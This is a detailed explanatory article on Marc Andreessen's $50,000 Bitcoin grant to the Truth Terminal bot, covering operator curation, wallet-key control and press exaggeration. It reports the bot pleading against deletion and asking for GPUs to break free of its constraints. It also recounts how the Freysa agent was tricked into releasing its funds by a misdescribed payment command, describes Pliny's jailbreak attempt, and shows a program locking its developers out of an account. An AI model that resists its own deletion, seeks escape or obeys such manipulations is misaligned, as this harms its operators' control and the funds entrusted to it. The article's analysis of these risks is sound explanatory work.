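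Andreessen described this connection as part of the bot's "exocortex", or external brain. He said the model had imagined that it had one, linked to the internet and able to carry out tasks for it, and that Ayrey had begun to build it. The Bitcoin wallet was an earlier example. In his interview with Agnew, Ayrey gives a compatible account of his relationship with the model, saying that it persuaded him, through its humour, to "take actions on its behalf". He does not mention the image generator or a fee.

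The price was high for the images alone. In 2024 OpenAI charged developers about four cents for a standard DALL-E image, so $1,000 would have bought 25,000. If the fee was a real payment, most of it must have been for Ayrey's work. But he had set up the wallet, and by Andreessen's own account money for the bot was in effect money for Ayrey. The fee may therefore have been only an agreement between Ayrey and his model that $1,000 of the grant was now his.

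The one known purchase, an image generator, used two per cent of the grant and was not on the list that Andreessen had approved. It might count as an upgrade, but the bot had asked for tuning, which changes a model's weights, and the image generator did not change them.

Andreessen is also the only source for it. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, a Spanish-language column, gives the same price and purpose, but nothing in it suggests that the writer learned of the payment from anyone else. Pirate Wires shows samples of the bot's art, which confirm that it acquired a way to make pictures but not how much this cost. A Bitcoin payment would have left a public record of a transfer of about 0.017 Bitcoin at the July price, but none of these accounts points to one.

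In October, Andreessen said that the bot was already fantasising about what to do with the remaining $49,000. He had subtracted $1,000 from the original grant, and the figure was out of date if Ayrey had kept the money in Bitcoin. The remainder would then have been about 0.85 Bitcoin, worth about $57,000 at the late-October price of roughly $67,000 per Bitcoin. That was more than the entire grant was worth in July.

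What became of the rest of the grant is unknown. Ayrey told Agnew about the model's training and its effect on him, and told Pirate Wires about the bot's later wealth and his plans for a research laboratory, but he did not account for the money in either interview. He may have spent it on the rented computers, which would have cost money every month, or on further training, or he may have left it untouched. Horowitz said in the podcast that Ayrey was constantly improving the bot's intelligence and humour, which would fit with spending on tuning, but Horowitz named no sum.

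Slight evidence suggests that the bot did not get its computer. In October, Andreessen's list of the bot's unfulfilled wishes still included a server farm in a forest, beside a stream, and the GPUs to break free of its constraints. Pirate Wires reports that when the bot endorsed GOAT, it said one of its aims was to raise enough money for its own data centre. These wishes do not rule out a purchase, since a model that already ran on its own machine might still have asked for a bigger one.

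By then the $50,000 was a small part of the money around the bot. Agnew values the tokens allocated to the bot at over a million dollars, at least twenty times the grant, and interviewers had this larger sum to ask Ayrey about.

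## How much of the request came from the model

Andreessen maintained in October 2024 that he had negotiated with a bot. Whether he was right depends on how the bot's messages were produced.

### From a reply to a post

A language model runs only when an operator's software gives it text to continue, called the context. In zhouzhou's transcript of the podcast, Andreessen says that Ayrey put replies that people had posted to the account and a memory of earlier sessions into Truth Terminal's context. Most chatbots of the time started each conversation afresh, but this memory let Truth Terminal return to its running jokes.

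Andreessen also said the bot adjusted its behaviour to the replies it read. Reading a reply does not change a model's weights, so a reply could affect later posts only if Ayrey used it for further training or his software kept it, or the bot's answer to it, in memory.

Llama 3 could process only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, or roughly 6,000 English words. The instructions, memories, replies and new draft all had to fit within that limit, so someone or something had to select what went in. Ayrey does not explain how this was done in his quoted remarks.

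The model posted from its simulated command line by writing "twitter post" followed by a message in quotation marks. A published log shows this command for the dream about the game of Go, posted on the account's first day. A notice above the command, partly in capitals, warns the model that it sometimes gets stuck on one train of thought. It tells the model always to return to Twitter and calls the posting command its best friend. Because the model was instructed to keep posting, the frequency of its posts is weak evidence of its own inclinations.

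The command produced only a draft, which Ayrey read and either published or dropped. A published post could then enter the memory and influence the next one.

### What Ayrey said about his part

Within days of the grant, Ayrey told International Business Times that the bot's "tweets are its own", but that he filtered its responses before posting "to check for isms and infohazards". The isms are racism, sexism and the like, and an infohazard is information that can harm people simply by reaching them. Ayrey later told Agnew that the model had produced infohazards so personal to him that he expected to lose a week's sleep.

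In mid-July Ayrey wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", according to Know Your Meme. If so, he approved every post in the exchange with Andreessen. The a16z page for the podcast credits Truth Terminal with generating its content "independently", but that could then be true only of the wording, not of the decision to post.

The posting times are consistent with a human reviewer. Five early posts with known times, from 17 June to 9 July, all went out between about 10 a.m. and 10:40 p.m. New Zealand time. This is weak evidence, because five posts at random times would all fall within a person's 16 waking hours about one time in eight.

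Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a newsletter timeline from October 2024, reports that on 7 July the account claimed to be sentient and accused Ayrey of having an affair. The publication of this accusation, which is not evidence of an affair, suggests that Ayrey did not filter out posts merely because they embarrassed him.

The only edit Ayrey admitted making in the exchange itself was removing a stray word after the Bitcoin address. Ayrey or his software must have supplied the address, because the model cannot have invented it. Bitcoin addresses contain check characters that catch typing errors, and a made-up address would pass the check less than once in a billion attempts.

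### Training texts, prompts and replies

Ayrey could influence the posts without writing any of them, starting with his choice of training texts. Andreessen believed these included the complete works of Nick Land, a philosopher whose writing inspired accelerationism, and writing by the media theorists Jean Baudrillard and Marshall McLuhan. Andreessen's manifesto names Land as one of its "patron saints", so Ayrey may have trained the bot partly on an author its future donor admired.

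That might explain some of the rapport between them, but Andreessen was unsure of his facts, and Ayrey describes the training set as his own chats. Ten long books would fill only about six megabytes, little more than one per cent of the 500 he mentions. Claude could also have brought these authors into the chats. The training texts made some subjects more likely to come up, but they could not determine how the bot would answer posts that Andreessen had not yet written.

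Prompts have a more direct effect. Ayrey asked the question about $5 million, and he had prompted the bot's pleas for its life in a similar way. In an early session he asked the newly trained model how it felt, a question that invites talk of feelings whatever produces the answer. The model replied that it felt a sting at the thought that he would probably delete it when he had finished playing.

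Ayrey claimed that the model had persuaded him to act for it, but in a podcast interview he said he had decided to play a gullible researcher whom the model manipulates into doing its bidding. Someone playing that part has a reason to ask questions that prompt the model to play its own, and the $5 million question would have served that purpose well.

The visible prompt for the budget came from Andreessen, who asked the bot what it needed. Ayrey may have added instructions that nobody else saw. Walker reports that Ayrey acknowledged prompting the model and then posting its output, but not what the prompts were.

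Ayrey also influenced whom the account answered, since he approved every reply before it appeared. He later did this more systematically. According to Pirate Wires, he built a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with crypto users after traders had besieged it. In July far fewer people were writing to the account, and almost any operator would have made sure the model saw a message from a famous billionaire. The model would still have written the reply.

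### Choosing among drafts

The software picks each word fragment partly at random, following the model's probabilities, so the same context can produce a different draft each time. An operator can generate several drafts and publish the one he likes best. Months after the grant, Ayrey told Agnew about a similar practice. "I select branches", he said, meaning possible continuations of the same text, and he described looking for the salient parts and moving towards novelty. He did not say how many drafts he generated. In his July statements, he mentioned only a check for offensive and hazardous material.

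An invented example shows how far an operator can steer a conversation by choosing which drafts to publish. An investor writes to a bot, and the model produces eight drafts. Three are obscene jokes, two are about loneliness, one is a poem, one is an insult to the investor and one is a remark that the bot could use a better computer. The operator publishes the remark about the computer. The investor asks what a computer would cost, and most of the next eight drafts are about computers and prices. Within a few rounds the bot is raising money, although the operator has written none of its messages.

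Choosing among drafts has a large effect, even without counting the investor's replies. Suppose that one draft in ten mentions money. An operator who always publishes the first draft will post about money 10 per cent of the time. If he generates eight drafts and chooses one about money whenever he can, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. The chance of five such posts in a row rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 17.

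A filter that only removes offensive drafts has a much smaller effect. In the table, this filter discards a tenth of all drafts but none about money. The table's figures are illustrative assumptions and do not describe Ayrey's practice.

| Share of drafts about money | Chance with an offence filter | Chance when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 34% |
| 10% | 11% | 57% |
| 20% | 22% | 83% |
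| 30% | 33% | 94% |

The posts were a fair sample of what the model tended to write if Ayrey did in July only what he said he did, but they also reflect his taste if he was already choosing among branches of its output.

An operator selecting the most persuasive fundraising messages would probably have left out the proposal to buy the donor, so the exchange is evidence against that kind of selection. It is harder to rule out that the operator selected messages for their comedy, which is what Andreessen enjoyed.

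### How Andreessen checked the bot

In podcast lines that are probably his, Andreessen says he first suspected that Ayrey was a comic genius posing as a bot. He changed his mind after reading the conversations Ayrey sent him, some of which are also on Infinite Backrooms. He reasoned that only the funniest person in the world, or someone with a lot of free time, could have made up so much original humour.

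The volume of text is good evidence against a man typing every joke himself, but weaker evidence against the model writing most of the material and a person selecting, trimming or adding a line. Ayrey could also have used Claude to produce any amount of text in a similar style. All the evidence came from Ayrey, whose honesty Andreessen was trying to check.

Andreessen tells the story as if the checks came before the grant, but the account was only 23 days old when he paid, so the months of private messages he recalls could not all have come before then.

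Andreessen might have known an earlier version of the model, since it talked to other chatbots on a Discord server before it had an X account. But that version cannot have been older than Llama 3, which Meta had released less than twelve weeks before the payment. Andreessen also says he discovered the bot after it had started posting on X, and The Information reports that he found it there.

More probably, the messages continued after the grant. Almost fifteen weeks passed between the payment and the podcast's publication on 22 October, long enough to count as "a few months". The phrase may also be inexact, because the transcript is a translated and reorganised version of the conversation. Either way, much of what convinced Andreessen probably reached him after he had paid, so his confidence in October is poor evidence of what he had verified in July.

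### Whether Ayrey nudged the bot

Blockworks's "best guess" is that Ayrey nudged the bot towards Andreessen. It questions why the bot engaged with him when hundreds of people had spent months promoting their own tokens to the account.

The comparison mixes two periods. The account had 113,000 followers when Blockworks wrote about it in October, and most of the token promoters came after the grant. Andreessen approached the bot in July. He followed it, called for its freedom and, as The Information reports, joked with it and flattered it. Because he was already talking to the bot, it could answer him without a nudge.

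Ayrey's public posts give the suspicion more support. The first wish list and the wallet announcement pushed the conversation towards money, though not specifically Andreessen's. The bot's claim to be discussing its own sale with Andreessen fits the suspicion best, because it was a new post that nobody had publicly asked for. Ayrey could have prompted it, but the earlier exchange with Andreessen was probably still in the bot's context, which would be enough to explain the post.

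Protos emphasises Ayrey's control over the bot. He modifies its code, could shut it down at any moment and, according to Protos, manages both the character and its dealings with Andreessen. The model could still have written every sentence, and Protos gives no example of a post that Ayrey wrote himself.

Ayrey and Andreessen both say the words came from the model. Both benefited from the story, Ayrey as the bot's maker and Andreessen as the man who had spotted it. But in the same days that Ayrey claimed the tweets were the bot's own, he volunteered that he supervised all of them. This made his creation look less impressive, which is some reason to believe the rest of his account. Blockworks' description of the posts as "a somewhat human-guided stream of consciousness" fits the evidence better than its guess about Andreessen does.

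### What the published logs can show

Readers can compare a command in the Infinite Backrooms logs with the post that appeared on X. A match suggests that Ayrey published the draft unchanged. The logs can also show standing instructions, such as the notice telling the model to return to Twitter, and how the bot behaved away from X. Know Your Meme reproduces a conversation in which one of the Claude copies scolds Truth Terminal for constantly bringing up Goatse, so the fixation did not arise only from Ayrey's choice of posts for X.

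A log of one successful draft does not show how many other drafts Ayrey threw away, which replies he left out of the context, or what prompts he had tried before. The log is also a text file, so its owner can edit or withhold it.

A complete, timestamped log of the drafts would show how selective Ayrey was. Someone could also give the same model the same context many times and count how many of its outputs contained a request for money. The smaller that share, the more Ayrey's choice among drafts would explain the original request. Neither Ayrey nor Andreessen has described such a test, and the reports on the grant cite no log of the drafts from 8 to 10 July.

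## Who held and could spend the Bitcoin

Even if the model wrote the request itself, it could not spend the Bitcoin just by writing. Someone had to hold the wallet's private key, and Ayrey later said he was managing the wallet.

### What it takes to spend Bitcoin

A Bitcoin wallet begins with a private key, a random number about 77 digits long. A program uses this number to calculate a second one, the public key, and turns the public key into a shorter address. These calculations are practically impossible to reverse, so the bot could post its address publicly on X without revealing the private key.

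Andreessen needed only the address to pay, and the public ledger then showed his payment there. To spend the Bitcoin, someone with the private key has to use it to sign a transaction that names the coins, the amount and the destination. The network's computers check the signature against the public key, but they do not check who or what produced it, and no bank can reverse the payment afterwards. If two people have copies of the private key, either can spend everything without asking the other.

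A language model cannot sign and send a Bitcoin transaction by itself. Signing requires exact arithmetic on very large numbers, which models like Llama 3 do unreliably, and the signed transaction must then be sent to the network. The model can pay someone only if another program reads its text, recognises an instruction to pay and signs with the key. The model's control over the money therefore depends on what that program does and who else has the key.

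| Link between model and wallet | Effect of writing "pay Ayrey $1,000" | Who can spend |
|---|---|---|
| None, though the model knows the address | Nothing, unless the operator acts on it | The operator |
| A program prepares payments for approval | A payment waits for the operator's signature | The operator |
| A program signs with a key the operator also has | The money moves at once | The model and the operator |
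| A program signs with a key no person has | The money moves at once | The model alone |

Anyone can send money to a public address, so receiving it requires no control over the wallet. Blockworks compares the bot's wallet to a billboard. Promoters had sent it more than 300 kinds of token, most of them worthless, so that people looking at its holdings would see their coins.

GOAT tokens run on the Solana blockchain, and a Bitcoin address cannot hold them, so the bot's fortune of October 2024 was in a different wallet from the one Andreessen paid. According to Protos, people had watched the Bitcoin wallet for three months, wondering whether the bot would find a way to make more money. The fortune came from strangers' gifts to the other wallet, not from anything the bot did with the grant.

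### Where the wallet came from

In zhouzhou's transcript, Andreessen says the bot imagined it had a Bitcoin wallet before it had one. This is a likely mistake for a model that writes inside a simulated command line, since it can type a command to check a balance and then make up the result. Andreessen says Ayrey responded by creating a real wallet and giving the bot access.

Siwei Guai Guai reports only the public part, in which Ayrey announced the wallet after the bot's $5 billion wish list. Both this account and Andreessen's can be true if the bot had imagined the wallet in private sessions and the joke on X later prompted Ayrey to mention the real one. But Andreessen's version suggests that the bot started it by expressing a need that Ayrey then met, while the public thread suggests that Ayrey did, since nobody there had asked for a wallet.

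In both versions, Ayrey set up the wallet. Arkham (2024), a blockchain analysis company, also says the bot relied on human intermediaries to create it. Arkham still sees the episode as a possible start of an economy in which programs own money, because crypto wallets do not require the identity checks that keep software from opening a bank account. The lack of checks made it easier for Ayrey to set up a wallet, which he could have done in seconds while the thread was still going, but it did not give the model the key.

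After Andreessen sent the money, Conor Grogan, a director at the crypto exchange Coinbase, offered to help the bot generate a wallet securely, according to International Business Times. The key to an existing Bitcoin address cannot be changed like a password, so Ayrey would have had to create a new wallet and move the coins there. International Business Times does not report whether Ayrey accepted the offer.

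Grogan's concern was reasonable, because a thief who copies a key from a badly protected computer can empty the wallet. This wallet also carried an unusual risk. If Ayrey had put the key into the model's context, the model could have repeated it in a draft. If he had then missed it in his review, any reader could have taken the money. The key was safest where the model could not read it.

Anyone can check whether the coins have moved by entering the address from the bot's post into a block explorer, a website that lists an address's transactions. The public ledger gives no names, but Fortune's *Bitcoin reportedly sent to wallet associated with Nancy Guthrie's ransom letter* (2026), about an unrelated kidnapping case, explains that investigators often make more progress when a wallet has dealt with a company that may have information about its owner.

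If the coins went to an exchange, Ayrey probably sold them, and the exchange would have a record of its customer. If they never moved, the grant did not directly pay for anything, and the $1,000 that Andreessen says the bot paid Ayrey did not come from that address. The ledger could not show whether a payment was the model's idea or Ayrey's, because the signature would look the same either way.

### Paying a bot and paying its maker

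Andreessen described the grant both as a deal he had negotiated with the bot and, in effect, as money sent to Ayrey. These descriptions are compatible, since the bot could negotiate the grant even if Ayrey received the money.

The second description is harder to reconcile with Andreessen's story that the bot then paid Ayrey for an image generator, because someone or something had to sign that payment. In the transcript, Andreessen says Ayrey had given the bot "access" to the wallet, which could mean any row of the table above, even just knowing the address and the balance. Andreessen describes no program that turned the bot's text into payments, so Ayrey most likely would have signed any transfer to himself.

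CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency data site, notes that AI agents are not legal entities. Software cannot own property, so without a trust or company to receive the grant, the Bitcoin most likely became Ayrey's property. Protos argues that he also took on an owner's duties, such as advertising truthfully and avoiding transactions with people under sanctions. It does not explain which of these American rules would bind a New Zealander, but the bot could not have taken on these duties in his place.

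### Pliny's attempt to get the money

Pliny, a pseudonymous hacker well known for jailbreaks (messages that get a model to ignore its maker's rules), tried to have the $50,000 sent to him. In the podcast, Andreessen says Pliny cracked every major new model soon after its release.

Strangers can jailbreak a model because it receives its operator's instructions and other people's messages as one stream of text. If a stranger's reply looks enough like an instruction, the model may follow it. Truth Terminal read strangers' replies and had no safety training, so it was probably an easy target.

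Even a perfect jailbreak would have produced only a draft in which the bot agreed to pay. Ayrey reviewed the drafts, and publishing one would not have moved any Bitcoin, because he would still have had to sign a transfer to Pliny's address. Pliny therefore had to fool Ayrey, and fooling the model was of little help. For the same reason, the bot could not spend the grant without Ayrey.

An AI agent called Freysa, which lacked this barrier, gave away all its cryptocurrency in November 2024. Its developers had connected a model to the funds, instructed it never to release them, and charged the public a fee for each attempt to get it to do so. After 481 failed attempts, one player told the model that its command for approving outgoing payments was meant for incoming ones, then offered a contribution. The model used the command to accept the offer, which sent the player the whole pot of about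 $47,000, nearly as much as Andreessen's grant.

### From Ayrey to a foundation

Ayrey explained the arrangement publicly once the bot's tokens had become valuable. IQ.wiki's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*, an entry in a crypto encyclopaedia, dates the disclosure to 21 October 2024. According to ChainCatcher's news item *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity designed to meet the bot's needs. He also said he would not change the bot's token holdings until there was a transparent way of making decisions.

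In the same statement, Ayrey disclosed that he personally held 1.25 million GOAT, which other people had given him. With about a billion GOAT in total, his holding was worth about $375,000 on paper at the $300 million market capitalisation that Andreessen cited. Ayrey said he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked for it to be fair.

Three months later, Ayrey announced the legal entity, a foundation to manage the bot's intellectual property and wallet assets and protect it from outside interference, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (23 January 2025). He called it a short-term solution on the way to making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. ChainCatcher adds that the foundation could afford to hire a team, award grants and buy equipment such as GPUs, which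 would cover the computer the bot had requested from Andreessen in July.

CryptoRank puts the bot's portfolio at $43 million, 860 times the original grant. It warns that most of the tokens would be hard to sell without ruining the projects behind them. For this reason, the bot's financial committee and Ayrey met the sale of its assets with caution, discussing at the beginning of January how to manage them without upsetting the market. On 21 January, in the foundation's first reported sale, they sold some of the bot's Fartcoin, another memecoin, privately to an anonymous buyer, who had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the price. They spent some of the proceeds on more GOAT.

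This sale probably did not meet the condition Ayrey had set in October. He had consulted a committee, but the public learned of the sale afterwards, the buyer was anonymous, and Ayrey still described a lasting council as something to build. Secrecy was practical, because traders who knew of a large sale in advance would have sold first and pushed the price down. The GOAT purchase is more awkward, because if Ayrey still had his own GOAT, he was helping to direct the bot's money into a token whose price affected his own wealth. An independent council could guard against that conflict of interest.

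A foundation changes who can legally direct the assets, but it does not disable old keys. Any copy Ayrey had would keep working until someone moved the assets to addresses with new keys. The foundation could also use a multi-signature wallet that requires, for example, three of five council members to sign each payment, so that one dishonest or careless member could not empty it.

Both arrangements would replace one human keyholder with several, and neither would let the model spend any funds. The announcement referred only to wallet assets in general, so it is unclear whether what remained of Andreessen's Bitcoin grant went to the foundation.

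### An account with sealed keys

By January 2025, there was already a counterexample to CryptoRank's statement that humans control the wallets of all AI agents. According to Phala Network's *Truth of AI Agent*, the account @tee_hee_he went live on X on 29 October 2024. Its makers, from the AI group Nous Research and the crypto projects Teleport and Flashbots, wanted to show that an AI account could have credentials its developers did not know.

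Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* uses Truth Terminal as its example of the problem its design is meant to solve. According to the paper, Truth Terminal's operator might pass on the model's output faithfully, but he also has access to the X account and the private key, so outsiders cannot tell whose decisions they are seeing. A promise to leave the account alone would not help, because nobody can prove that they have forgotten a password.

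The tee_hee_he software ran in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter while the program is running. The program generated the private key for an Ethereum wallet there and never released it. The developers had opened the X account themselves, so the program also had to lock them out. It changed the password for the account's email, then the one for X, to passwords that only it had. It also removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions through which the developers could have regained access. After that it posted every 30 minutes.

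To let outsiders check this, the processor issued a signed certificate containing the account's name and a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Anyone could build the program from the published source code, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the certificate. The write-up made this harder because it had "TODO" in place of the links to two of the software images.

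The developers disclosed other limits. They could switch off the machine at any time, and after seven days the program would reveal the account credentials so that they could recover the account. The language model ran outside the protected area, through a service called OpenRouter. The developers had to trust OpenRouter to return the model's real answers, because the sealed program would have posted any substituted text as the bot's.

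For Truth Terminal to have controlled Andreessen's money in this sense, Ayrey would have needed to generate the Bitcoin key inside such a machine and connect it to a program that signed payments without asking him. By Nous Research's account, keeping a private key sealed was the simple part. Controlling the prompts would have been harder, because if Ayrey could still choose what the model read and which drafts counted, he could have kept prompting it until it drafted a payment to him. To prevent that, he would have had to fix those choices in published code before the money arrived.

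The resulting bot could have spent $50,000 without his permission. It would also have lost his protection against Pliny, who would have needed to fool only the model.

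## How the press told the story

Journalists covered the grant in July 2024, in the days after the payment, again in October as GOAT rose in price, and from December in profiles of Ayrey and retellings of the affair. The July reports were short and light in tone, but the three main ones all said that Ayrey checked the bot's posts. Some of the most widely copied accounts from October onwards left that out.

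The table compares the main pieces on how much the bot did alone, what the money was for and who received it.

| Piece | Date | The bot's autonomy | Purpose of the money | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | July 2024 | "Autonomous", though Ayrey prompts it and posts the results | Its projects and its independence | The bot |
| International Business Times | July 2024 | Writes its own posts, which Ayrey filters | Its projects | The bot's wallet |
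| Siwei Guai Guai | July 2024 | Writes its own posts, which Ayrey reviews and selects | Processors, model improvements, savings, a token | The bot |
| a16z | October 2024 | "Autonomous", works "independently" | Not given | The bot |
| Blockworks (timeline) | October 2024 | Writes posts that Ayrey approves | Not given | The bot |
| Protos | October 2024 | Semi-autonomous, under Ayrey's control | Not given | Ayrey |
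| The Information | Late 2024 | Promoted GOAT without a prompt from Ayrey | Ayrey's project | The bot |
| Pirate Wires | March 2025 | Succeeded "all on its own" | A processor, tuning, financial security | The bot |
| MDZ | Probably 2026 | Reads and posts autonomously | Its experiments | The bot |

Only Protos names Ayrey as the recipient. That is right in substance, because he managed the wallet, but the article's headline still says Andreessen gave the money to "an AI agent".

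### July 2024: a curiosity

Walker calls the bot "supposedly autonomous" in his first sentence and drops the "supposedly" two paragraphs later. That is hard to defend, because he then reports that Ayrey prompts the model and posts what it writes. He also calls the grant a milestone in the development of AI. It was new for a famous investor to publicly answer a bot's request for money and pay, but the bot had shown no new technical ability, since many models in 2024 could write a funny request for money.

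The summary at the top of the International Business Times report lists a token launch among the projects Andreessen was funding, but in the article the token is a separate plan that the bot mentions after its three budget items. Siwei Guai Guai also lists issuing tokens among the things the donation would allow. In July, three months before GOAT existed, readers who saw only the summaries could therefore conclude that Andreessen had paid for a cryptocurrency.

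The claim that the bot raised money to escape also dates from this first wave of coverage. Walker's headline says the bot received $50,000 to "Free Itself", but his text says it would use the grant to "remain independent", which implies it already was. The headline has some basis in the thread, where Andreessen called for the bot's freedom and the bot asked for release and its own computer.

To escape, the bot would have had to run somewhere beyond Ayrey's control. Nothing in the budget would have achieved that, since even the computer would have belonged to him. The bot did talk about escaping when it asked for money, but Andreessen did not pay for an escape, and no report describes an attempt.

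### October 2024: the start of a fortune

Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that on 10 October the bot posted about a "new species of goatse", which it named Goatseus Maximus. An outsider used the name for a token on Pump.fun and, according to MDZ, tagged the bot on X. The bot endorsed the token, which had reached a market capitalisation of $346 million by 16 October.

The Information says that the bot promoted GOAT "unprompted" by Ayrey. Blockworks' newsletter article *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* more cautiously calls the endorsement an "apparently independent choice". Even if Ayrey asked nothing, the stranger's message prompted the bot, and the name came from the bot's own posts. It also took little to make the bot discuss a token. Pirate Wires reports that the bot once posted about one because somebody had threatened to throw it into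 a bathtub with a microwave.

By the middle of the month, a simpler story was circulating, in which Andreessen funded an AI and the AI launched a memecoin. Protos called this fake news and blamed confirmation bias, because it suited crypto traders, libertarians and accelerationists.

Headlines also spread the claim that AI created the GOAT memecoin. In the Boing Boing post *AI chatbots spawn shock meme cult, birth $258 million crypto empire*, Frauenfelder (2024) attributes his account of the chatbots to a YouTuber. The headline omits that attribution and presents the market capitalisation of a stranger's token as an empire founded by chatbots. blocmates' interview *Truth Terminal Creator Andy Ayrey on GOAT, AI Agents & Meme Coins* (29 October 2024) lists how AI launched its first memecoin among its topics. The list also includes the question of who made GOAT, which suggests that the AI did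 not.

Both a16z and Ayrey acknowledged that the bot did not launch GOAT. The bot contributed the name, the joke and an audience, which are most of what a memecoin offers buyers, so the false claim that it launched the coin was easy to believe.

Ayrey sometimes encouraged such mistakes. He said the bot had created a website for GOAT and co-registered its domain name, but Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* reports that it had done neither.

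Some publications seem to have copied their description of the bot. BeInCrypto, another crypto news site, says that it "independently manages its Twitter account and generates content without human involvement". IQ.wiki's entry *Andy Ayrey* contains the same sentence almost word for word. Both resemble a16z's page for the podcast, which calls the bot autonomous and its posts independent, but "without human involvement" rules out a human reviewer more firmly than either of those words. The IQ.wiki entry alone shows the error, because it goes on to quote a post of 21 October in which Ayrey traces the model to "my process of writing a shitpost of a research paper".

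The AI's supposed autonomy also helped sell GOAT. Blockworks wrote in its timeline that investors could justify choosing GOAT over millions of other memecoins because AI agents had spent months preparing it. The newsletter called the label "AI agent memecoin" only half true, since Ayrey approved the posts, and added that the average person did not really care. Anyone who held GOAT had a financial reason to repeat the story that the AI acted on its own.

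### What linked the grant to GOAT

No report shows that any of Andreessen's Bitcoin was used to create or buy GOAT. The grant was linked to the token through the publicity it brought the account, which had about 8,500 followers just after the grant and 63,400 when Ettinger wrote about it for the Daily Dot in October. Some of the new followers must have come for GOAT, which was already rising, but the bot had a sizeable audience before the token appeared.

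The grant also gave the bot a credential. MDZ argues that buyers rushed in because they saw a bot with Andreessen's backing promoting a token. This is plausible, although the article cites no buyers. Traders choosing among many memecoins could easily repeat that a well-known crypto investor had given this bot money, whatever his reasons. But the grant was weak evidence about GOAT, since Andreessen made it three months before the token existed.

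Several outlets, including the Daily Dot, made the payment sound like a stronger endorsement by calling it an investment, and MDZ said the bot had secured venture capital. An investment suggests that someone has examined a business and expects a profit, but Andreessen chose a grant because he saw no such business.

### Market capitalisation and the bot's wallet

The largest numbers in the October coverage describe the GOAT token, not the bot. They are market capitalisations, which multiply the last traded price by the number of tokens. There are about a billion GOAT, so at 30 cents each the total was about $300 million. Someone who bought 100 GOAT at that price spent $30, and that trade was enough to set the value of all the other tokens, though their owners received no money from it.

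Blockworks' timeline puts the combined holdings of Ayrey and the bot at about 0.3 per cent of the GOAT supply, all of it received as gifts. At the $450 million market capitalisation it quotes, their share was worth $1.35 million. Ayrey disclosed that 1.25 million GOAT were his own, which leaves roughly 1.75 million for the bot.

This estimate is consistent with a Blockworks report, which valued the bot's public wallet at more than $500,000 when GOAT's market capitalisation was just under $300 million. At 30 cents each, 1.75 million GOAT would come to $525,000, which implies that GOAT made up nearly all the wallet's value at the time.

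On this estimate, the bot's GOAT would be worth a million dollars only once the price passed 57 cents, at a market capitalisation of about $570 million. On 22 October, a16z titled its podcast page "The AI Bot That Became a Crypto Millionaire" but gave GOAT's value as $300 million, which made the title premature. Blockworks soon put the token's market capitalisation at more than $800 million, less than two weeks after its launch, which made the bot's share worth about $1.4 million on paper.

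Selling would have brought in less. Many tokens trade against a shared pool of the token and another currency. In the usual design, the price is the ratio of the two amounts, and every trade leaves their product unchanged. As an invented example, suppose a pool with no fees holds 10 million GOAT and $3 million, so the price is 30 cents.

If the bot's 1.75 million GOAT are sold into this pool, the pool then holds 11.75 million. To keep the product the same, its dollars must fall to about $2.55 million, so the seller receives $447,000 instead of the $525,000 the tokens were worth at the starting price. The price drops below 22 cents, and the market capitalisation falls by about $83 million. Someone selling 100 million GOAT, worth $30 million at the starting price, would receive only $2.7 million. A deeper pool would reduce the effect, but no pool could pay every holder the quoted price.

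The bot's holdings did not grow out of the grant either. Ettinger reports in the Daily Dot that the wallet's nearly half a million dollars came from memecoin traders' donations. Those donors would have had the same motive if Andreessen's coins had never left the original address. Rekt News (2024) wrote that the bot had "turned Andreessen's $50k research grant into a memetic superweapon", and looser versions have it turning $50,000 into millions. That would have required someone to spend the Bitcoin on tokens that then rose, and no account describes such a purchase.

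The grant could have helped indirectly if Ayrey used it to make the account more entertaining and so more attractive to donors. The only reported purchase is the $1,000 image generator. GOAT's name and founding joke were text, and the bot had been writing similar jokes before the grant.

Drawing on these sums, Blockworks argued in its article on the absurdist bot that AI companies attracted plenty of attention but too little revenue, and that memecoins turn attention into money. Truth Terminal is a poor model for a business based on this idea, because donors gave it tokens when its endorsement was rare and seemed spontaneous. A company that openly sold endorsements would lose that advantage, and thousands of similar bots would not be novel. Blockworks also reported that the turn towards crypto surprised Ayrey, who described himself as "not a crypto person at all".

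### Profiles and later retellings

From December 2024, reporters took more interest in Ayrey himself. Wired and TechCrunch published profiles of him, and The Information began a long feature on crypto and AI by describing his life before Andreessen noticed the bot.

CoinDesk's *The Truth Terminal* (10 December 2024) introduces the bot as proof that decentralised AI "can make crypto". This is wrong if it means creating tokens, though it could also mean earning them. "Decentralised" is also a poor description, because one man ran the model, reviewed its posts and managed its wallet. The introduction to Agnew's interview is more carefully worded, describing the bot as having "limited autonomy" to post and saying that the token arose in response to its social media activity.

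Pirate Wires covers the model's origins in more detail than most outlets and credits "a crypto bro" with making GOAT, but it concludes that Truth Terminal reached a certain level of success all on its own. A few lines earlier, it quotes Ayrey on "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet", so he was still choosing what the public saw in 2025. The success also depended on Andreessen's attention, the stranger who made GOAT and the people who sent tokens.

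MDZ's column, which appears to date from 2026, adds new claims to the story. It opens by saying that the AI has earned $66 million and cannot spend a cent, but later says that it spent $1,000 of Andreessen's grant on image generation. MDZ gives the $66 million as the value of the bot's tokens when GOAT's market capitalisation peaked at about $1 billion. If all of it had been GOAT, the bot would have owned 6.6 per cent of the supply, more than 30 times its estimated share in October 2024. If the figure is right, most of the sum must have come from other tokens. Fartcoin is the most likely source, since Pirate Wires reports that its market capitalisation reached $2.4 billion in January 2025.

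MDZ also says that the bot invented a Bitcoin address when Andreessen asked for one, and that Ayrey created a real wallet at the last moment and corrected the post before the money could be lost. Siwei Guai Guai's July coverage contradicts this, reporting that Ayrey announced the wallet before anyone had offered money. It is also doubtful that the money was in danger, since ordinary wallet software would almost certainly have rejected an invented address. The story may come from Andreessen's remark on the podcast that the bot had imagined owning a wallet before it had one.

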